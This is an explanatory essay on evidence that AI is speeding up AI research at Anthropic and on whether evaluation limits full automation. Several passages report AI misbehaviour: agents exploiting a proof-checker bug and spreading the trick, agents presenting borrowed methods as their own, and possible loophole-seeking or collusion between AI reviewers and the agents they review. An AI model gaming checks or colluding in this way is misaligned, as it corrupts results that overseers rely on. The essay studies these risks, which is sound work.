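A poll can cover all of a person's work. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

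Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised Anthropic for not explaining what it had asked or how long people had spent answering. The wording of the question can change the answers a great deal. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI made them three times as fast at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who uses AI to finish three minor analyses in the time one used to take is three times as fast, but the second and third may not be worth much.

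In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them, because they have to compare working with AI to working without it, which they may not have done for a year or more.

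Controlled experiments avoid this problem by randomly deciding when people may use AI. METR's first experiment, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. A second began that August with newer tools and more developers, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged its results unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most reluctant to give it up, so the experiment likely underestimated the benefit. Lower pay also changed who took part, and the researchers could not reliably measure how much time developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

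Even an accurate average for individuals would not measure how fast the company is moving. If every researcher prepares experiments four times as fast but the number of processors stays the same, many experiments will wait in a queue. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

### How much of the work AI leads

Another approach is to estimate how much of the research AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measures responsibility better than counting lines of code does. But Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and model judges can share the biases of the models they assess.

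Claude's share of the work also doesn't directly measure the speed-up. If Claude's 26% took no human time and everything else stayed the same, people would finish the same work in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The actual speed-up could be much higher, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or lower if supervising Claude takes a lot of time.

Extrapolating from the share is also risky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes this conceivable, but people tend to hand over the easiest work first.

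### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these measures concern what goes into research. A more direct approach is to check whether the models are improving faster. METR did this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with far more access to the company than outsiders usually get.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined data on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The data included results for unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR accepts no payment for such work, but Anthropic let METR use its models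 for free, mostly to analyse the data.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis of the scores. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

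This judgement applies only to what METR calls well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result extends to more complex work. This matters because research taste, which agents lacked most in the open-ended research experiments, is especially hard to capture in well-specified tasks.

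METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, then on that guess AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the earlier pace. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain, and thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

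Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic removed it from the published version. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and METR reported that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted material, and to publish its overall conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

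The redacted evidence may make a stronger case than the public evidence, as Mowshowitz believes. But METR also reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. The public can therefore examine the benchmark trend but has to trust the judgement about its cause.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the central estimate of the speedup in the private version of the report was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

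The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI began contributing much, where AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the pace is below or above 2.

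### A jump or a steeper trend

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. In 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable family of models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the released models' scores could fit a single jump at that point, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and he considers their scores incompatible with a single jump.

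A combination of the two is harder to exclude. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with several other trend lines. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the data quite well. Some of the unreleased models also appear to be versions of released ones, because they share a date and their scores are less than two points apart. If so, the graph contains less independent evidence than the number of models on it suggests.

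If the trend includes a jump, the underlying acceleration is smaller, and the jump may not happen again. More models would help separate the two possibilities, because the gap from the old trend would keep growing if the new trend is steeper but stay constant after a jump.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

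1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If algorithms used to supply half of it and the growth of training compute doesn't change, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two are about equally important, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, which gives a range of four to nine.
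3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase is larger still. Her rough estimate is ten.

Some Anthropic staff have informally reported that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, close to her estimate. But her estimate depends heavily on the second step. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling the rate of progress would take about five times the labour instead of nine.

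A tenfold increase is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work. Even if that part took no human time, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. Claude may be speeding them up that much, but the 26% estimate doesn't measure its effect on the work that people lead.

Cotra's third step shows how quickly research input must grow to sustain a faster pace. Suppose input had to triple each year to maintain the old pace. In the growth model, it has to increase ninefold each year to maintain twice that pace. If hiring and new processors still only triple it, AI has to supply another threefold increase every year to prevent a slowdown. A doubled pace that lasts for several years would therefore be strong evidence that AI's contribution to research keeps growing.

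Even then, progress would be steady at the new pace. The acceleration would compound only if AI's contribution grew fast enough to keep raising the pace, from twice the old one to three times and then four. METR compared two periods and found a higher rate in the later one, but we can't tell from that whether the rate is still rising.

The growth model shows that one year of data may not be enough to tell a fading gain from a compounding one. In the earlier example, a tool that quadrupled research input once raised the average pace over the first year to about 1.5 times the old one, which is also the lower end of METR's confidence interval. The example doesn't explain Anthropic's results, because it uses invented exponents and tracks algorithmic efficiency instead of benchmark scores.

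Burtsev defines a reproduction number for AI research, by analogy with the number of people each infected person infects. The effect of a small improvement grows with each development cycle if the number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, if people and processors drive it. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, because the first few cycles add very little.

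METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is a reason to take compounding seriously. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how thoroughly METR could rule them out. According to the subtitle of Cotra's article, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds.

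Anthropic has argued that its evidence implies compounding acceleration even if Claude never develops good research taste. People would spend their time setting directions, a small part of the work, and each of them would direct far more research. But if setting directions is 5% of the work and gets no faster, the whole process can become at most 20 times as fast. The gains could build on each other until they approached that limit, and further acceleration would then require AI to help with the remaining 5%.

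To tell whether the loop is getting stronger, researchers would have to measure how much each new generation of models adds to research productivity. This requires a swap test between an older and a newer model, like METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Repeating the pilot for each generation, on a wider range of research, would show whether the benefit per point of capability is rising from 9% towards 15%.

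Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, the number of researchers and engineers, the computing power used for experiments, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI models for their own research. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of an acceleration comes from better AI models and how much from running more copies of them.

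## Is evaluation the main obstacle to automating AI research?

AI can speed up research without running it. People still choose the research goals, check the results and manage the computers, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). To automate AI research completely, a company would have to give all three jobs to AI. Some researchers think checking results is the hardest to hand over, because AI systems can produce far more ideas and results than anyone can reliably judge.

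The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can generate candidate ideas cheaply.
2. Progress depends on picking out the good ones.
3. AI systems can't yet make that choice reliably.
4. Nothing else holds automation back more.

If the first three premises are true, evaluation is an obstacle to automating AI research. Calling it the main obstacle also depends on the fourth premise, which is the hardest to support because it requires comparing evaluation with every other obstacle.

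Evaluation here includes judging an idea before testing it, which takes research taste, and judging what the results show. An automated laboratory would need both skills. If it interpreted its results correctly but chose poor experiments, it would still waste most of its computing power.

### Who makes the argument

In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu wrote that "one bottleneck recurs everywhere: the evaluator". They treat a system's ability to evaluate its own work as the foundation for every other kind of self-improvement.

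In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. They argue that feedback would have to grow as quickly as the systems it guides, measure general intelligence instead of a few isolated tasks, and keep working once the systems surpass people. Without such feedback, improvement could stall or go wrong. But they list evaluation alongside six other possible bottlenecks without ranking them, so the paper supports the third premise more than the fourth.

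Wen and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument. After their agents beat human researchers at supervising a strong model with a weak one, they concluded that the main bottleneck was "moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals". However, they were writing only about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Eleven participants were current or former employees of leading AI companies. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Many thought that AI lacked creativity. Two instead thought the difficulty was validation, because AI can easily produce many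 ideas but can't easily tell which are good.

Three other participants also stressed evaluation:

- A scientist at a leading company thought that a model must reach a certain level before it can improve itself. As a simplified test, the scientist asked, "Can it rank its own answers?" Models had only recently become able to do this. Once they could do it well enough, human time would no longer limit progress.
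- A PhD student described the value of research ideas as having a long tail, with many mediocre ideas and a few that matter a great deal. Experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones, and models tend to learn what is typical.
- A researcher at a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at judging ideas in fields they had not trained on.

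Two people out of 25 is little support for the argument, but the interviewers recorded which obstacles came up and did not ask everyone to rank them. The count therefore doesn't measure how many of the researchers accept the argument. The sample was also small and selective, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and ten of those came through professional contacts or recommendations. Field developed the categories alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

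*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that some participants thought AI would need a breakthrough to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. But 12 of the 21 who gave a clear view expected existing scaling trends to continue until AI matched human researchers.

### How a slow step limits the speed-up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the effect of a step that does not get faster. If evaluation takes a share *f* of the work and everything else becomes *k* times as fast, then

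speed-up = 1 / [*f* + (1 − *f*) / *k*]

If evaluation takes 20% of research time and the rest becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 units of time to 20 + 8 = 28, making research about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, research would be only five times as fast.

| Share spent on evaluation | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
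| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The 20% is only an illustration, and the true share probably varies a lot between projects. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. In such a project, people could do all the evaluation and still get a large speed-up. Wen and colleagues expect checking to become harder if future agents learn only to raise a score, because the agents may find methods that work but nobody understands.

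When AI makes ideas easier to generate, researchers may also have more of them to evaluate. Suppose AI's ideas are worse on average, so researchers have to evaluate twice as many for each success. Evaluation then takes 40 units of time instead of 20, and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.1. If AI instead makes evaluation twice as fast, the speed-up rises from 3.6 to 5.6.

Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code, because human review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site and found that this automated review would have caught only about a third of them, though that would still be useful to human reviewers.

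Amdahl's law applies to any other slow step too. If experiments take 20% of the time and can't go faster, they also limit the overall speed-up to fivefold. The law therefore shows why a bottleneck matters but doesn't identify which step is the bottleneck.

### Cheap ideas and good choices

Some evidence supports the first premise. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

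However, a large number of ideas may contain little variety. In early tests, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before the agents started work. The agents made much less progress than when they received only broad directions and developed their own ideas as they worked. Many ideas in the pool were versions of the same few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work.

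A simple calculation shows why the second premise is plausible. Suppose the values of ideas follow a normal distribution, and a judge picks the idea it rates highest out of *n*. If the judge's ratings have a correlation of *r* with the true values, then

expected value of the chosen idea = *r* × *m<sub>n</sub>*

where *m<sub>n</sub>* is the average highest value among *n* ideas. The results, in standard deviations above an average idea, are:

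| Correlation of ratings with true value | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 1.0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A judge whose ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with the ideas' true values does almost as well with 10 ideas as a judge with a correlation of 0.3 does with 1,000. If the ratings are unrelated to the true values, more ideas don't help. So when ideas are easy to generate, improving the judgement helps more than adding ideas. And if a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest, as the PhD student suggested, a poor choice loses even more value than this table shows.

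One objection is that nobody needs to choose between ideas in advance if they can all be tried. Training runs in the weak-to-strong project took less than two hours each, so the agents could test an idea quickly and drop it if it failed. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so filtering ideas by human taste would have ruled out good methods. Wen and colleagues suggest that such research may need a diverse set of ideas more than it needs taste in choosing them.

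Testing many ideas and keeping those that score best works only if the tests take little computing power and the score is reliable. When one experiment takes thousands of processor-hours, a company can test only a few ideas. It must then either judge which ideas are promising before testing them or rely on small experiments whose results may not hold at full scale.

Another objection is that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark argues that the field mostly advances by enlarging a system that works, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Inventions such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, are rare. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas but thinks it may not need to. He thinks there is a more than 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of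 2028. An Anthropic essay makes the same case about incremental progress, but Clark co-founded the company and co-wrote the essay, so the two sources aren't independent.

The objection is convincing for engineering problems with an obvious test, such as a training run that keeps crashing. It is less convincing for small improvements in a model's abilities, which are among the hardest changes to evaluate. Detecting a gain of 2 percentage points can take thousands of runs, and a change that improves one measure may worsen another.

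In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects agents to be good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a lower error doesn't always produce a model that people find more useful. He thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together while tracking many measures. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks.

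### Where the argument is strongest

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate them:

| Kind of work | Examples | How people evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | Reducing a model's error in predicting text | They read the score |
| Normal science | Most research in physics and biology | They interpret results, test predictions, run further experiments and check the mathematics |
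| Conceptual work | Philosophy, thinking about the long-term future, overall strategies for AI safety | They think about it and argue |

The third premise is weakest when the goal is to raise a score. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, that public benchmarks measure. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers'. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Eight hours is a short time for research, but the agents clearly could choose among their own ideas when they had a score to judge them by.

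Agents have done better on some scored tasks than on others. Clark cites PostTrainBench, where agents train small models to do better on particular benchmarks. In April 2026, models trained by the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while versions of the same models trained by professional researchers scored 51%.

Automating the search for a higher score still leaves people with the harder evaluation problem of deciding which score is worth raising. The agents in Anthropic's study did not decide which kinds of misbehaviour mattered or whether the benchmarks measured them properly. Liu and colleagues warn that when the evaluation criteria differ from the real objective, a self-improvement loop can move in the wrong direction even if it is changing the right part of the system.

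There is direct evidence that agents judge poorly in normal science. In the shadow evaluations, they drew general conclusions from a few failed tests, and in Epoch's experiment they presented weak or borrowed methods as contributions. But Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this kind of work, because people have a good record of evaluating it. An AI researcher that only has to match the best human experts doesn't need a superhuman evaluator, because human experts already judge work at that level.

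People evaluate research partly by relying on what they know about their colleagues. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist judging whether a string theory textbook is accurate could check its contents, but could also ask who wrote it and how. People can often assume that a colleague is trying to do good research. They have less reason to assume this about an AI agent that may be looking for loopholes in how it is scored, so they have to check its work more carefully.

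In conceptual work, no experiment or proof settles the question, and experts can disagree for decades. Without agreed answers, it is hard to train an AI judge or even to measure whether one has improved. The case that evaluation is the main obstacle is therefore strongest for conceptual work, although Carlsmith notes that current models already seem decent at philosophy and that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments.

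How much evaluation holds back the automation of AI research depends on the mix of work. Making models more capable involves a lot of measurable improvement, along with normal science. Keeping a far more capable system safe probably requires more conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to consider and whether the evidence rules them out. AI companies could therefore automate much of the work on capabilities while still depending on people to judge whether the models are safe.

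Carlsmith hopes to narrow this gap by automating experimental alignment research first. Automated researchers could then test ways of making difficult judgements easier, such as dividing them into smaller questions or having AI systems debate the answer. The methods that worked could help people evaluate conceptual research. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation because much commercially valuable work depends on it.

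### Whether AI is getting better at evaluation

The third premise may not hold for long. In Anthropic's test of research judgement on 129 unproductive moments, the models' win rate rose from 51% to 64% in about five months. The difference is about two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The judge had an easier task than the models because it knew how each session had turned out. A self-improving system could likewise grade its past decisions once the results were in, then train on those grades to make better decisions, though its grades for options it had not tried would still be guesses.

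*EvalResearchBench* (2026) tests whether agents can build evaluations. Running a full benchmark after every change takes time and money, so an agent that could design a faster, cheaper substitute would speed up the self-improvement loop. The agents design, test and revise an evaluation without access to the systems used for the final check or to those systems' reference scores. This restriction is realistic because an evaluator in a self-improvement loop has to work on versions that do not yet exist when it is designed.

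Genewein and colleagues describe two ways evaluation could keep up with more capable systems. AI could create new tests, for example with one system setting problems for another. Alternatively, developers could give AI an open-ended goal that requires general intelligence, such as making scientific progress. Such a goal would be harder to exhaust than a benchmark, but the feedback would be slow and sparse.

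In one experiment, agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to other agents. Some agents objected, warned their peers, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The experimenters thought these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call for human help. AI reviewers may therefore be able to catch faults that an automated checker misses, but developers would have to give them some authority and prevent them from colluding with the agents they review.

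### Computing power

The fourth premise depends on how evaluation compares with other obstacles. Computing power came up in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, more than any other constraint they counted. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

An earlier set of interviews separates computing power from evaluation more clearly. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined a fully automated company in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in mental work. The copies would have the same skills as the people they replaced, so they could judge ideas and results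 equally well. The participants still estimated that progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments would take time and processors.

These were uncertain guesses from five people, but they suggest that even if AI could evaluate research as well as humans do, limited computing power would still be a large obstacle to faster progress. It would not prevent automation, since a laboratory could run without human researchers and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments. But if AI can't evaluate research reliably, people have to stay involved. Evaluation is therefore more likely to be the main obstacle to automating research than to accelerating it.

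The two obstacles also affect each other, because good judgement saves experiments. Suppose experiments take 40% of a project's time, evaluation 20% and everything else 40%. AI first makes everything else ten times as fast, and then one more thing changes:

| Further change | Total speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| Evaluation also becomes ten times as fast | 2.2 |
| Better judgement halves the experiments needed | 2.3 |
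| Experiments also become ten times as fast | 3.6 |

With these invented shares, experiments are the larger obstacle. But halving the number of experiments through better judgement helps slightly more than making evaluation ten times as fast, so the quality of evaluation can matter as much as its speed.

Participants in the Forethought interviews disagreed about how much computing power a better choice of experiments would save. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits any further gain. Another thought AI could choose better by reading the entire research literature. A third suggested that a small share of experiments provides most of the value, in which case an AI that could identify them would make much better use of the same processors.

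More processors would also help, but companies can't always get them quickly. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, saw shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory as a limit on how fast AI could grow, according to *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026).

### Data and originality

Data came up in five of the interviews by Field and colleagues. One scientist at a leading company thought it might determine how far self-improvement can go. AI can generate more data, but Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models can get worse when developers repeatedly train them on their own unfiltered output. Developers can avoid this by using computing power to improve the output and keeping only the best of it.

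This makes the shortage of data partly an evaluation problem. In mathematics, a proof checker can identify good training examples, so more computing power can produce more useful data. Research plans have no such checker, and a weak judge would fill the training data with plausible mistakes.

Originality is another candidate for the main obstacle, and one more independent of evaluation. In "The Day After AGI", a World Economic Forum conversation in January 2026, Hassabis said that coming up with a question or theory is much harder than solving an existing problem, according to the transcript in A Letter a Day. He thought AI would eventually manage it, but that one or two ingredients might still be missing. He also thought it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without a human.

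Genewein and colleagues discuss a stronger version of this view, the abstraction barrier. According to this hypothesis, models trained on human work can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. They think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity.

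Nobody has run that experiment, but recent mathematics provides some evidence that AI can be original. The same paper cites an AI-built proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. It also cites a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, written in a form that a computer can check. People had posed both questions, but the proofs needed new arguments. They suggest that AI can be original when it has a clear problem and a reliable way to check its answer, which fits the view that evaluation is scarcer than originality. But mathematics, unlike AI research, needs few expensive experiments.

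### Many small losses

Lambert doubts that any single obstacle explains the limits on self-improvement. He thinks that AI will become central to building AI, but that losses at many points will make progress look more linear than exponential. He calls this "lossy self-improvement".

Besides the narrowness of the tasks that agents can automate, Lambert describes two sources of loss. First, extra agents become less useful. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people can get much more out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Second, people will continue to decide who gets computing power worth billions of dollars. He considers this a small source of friction, but one that better models won't remove.

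Poor evaluation contributes to some of these losses. If agents could judge which tasks were worth doing, a researcher wouldn't have to think of all 300. But better evaluation wouldn't make similar models propose more varied ideas, and it wouldn't settle who controls the processors. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before doesn't refute Lambert, because it applies to well-specified tasks, where he also expects AI to do well.

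A more direct way to compare the obstacles would be to remove them one at a time. Researchers could give the same agents more computing power, better starting ideas, or an expert who decides which results to trust, and see which change helps most. A few existing experiments cover parts of this comparison:

- In Anthropic's study of misbehaviour, giving agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. This suggests that a lack of ideas was not holding them back, at least on problems with a score.
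- In the weak-to-strong project, a different broad direction for each agent did help, which Wen and colleagues attribute to greater variety.
- In the shadow evaluations, more computing power would probably not have helped, since both agents left much of their budget unspent and made poor use of the criticism they received.

This suggests that judgement limits agents that do open-ended research alone more than computing power does. Inside AI companies, people still supply most of that judgement and experiments have to share limited processors, so computing power may limit progress more. Judgement would become the bigger limit there too if companies removed people from the process before AI could judge research as well as people do.
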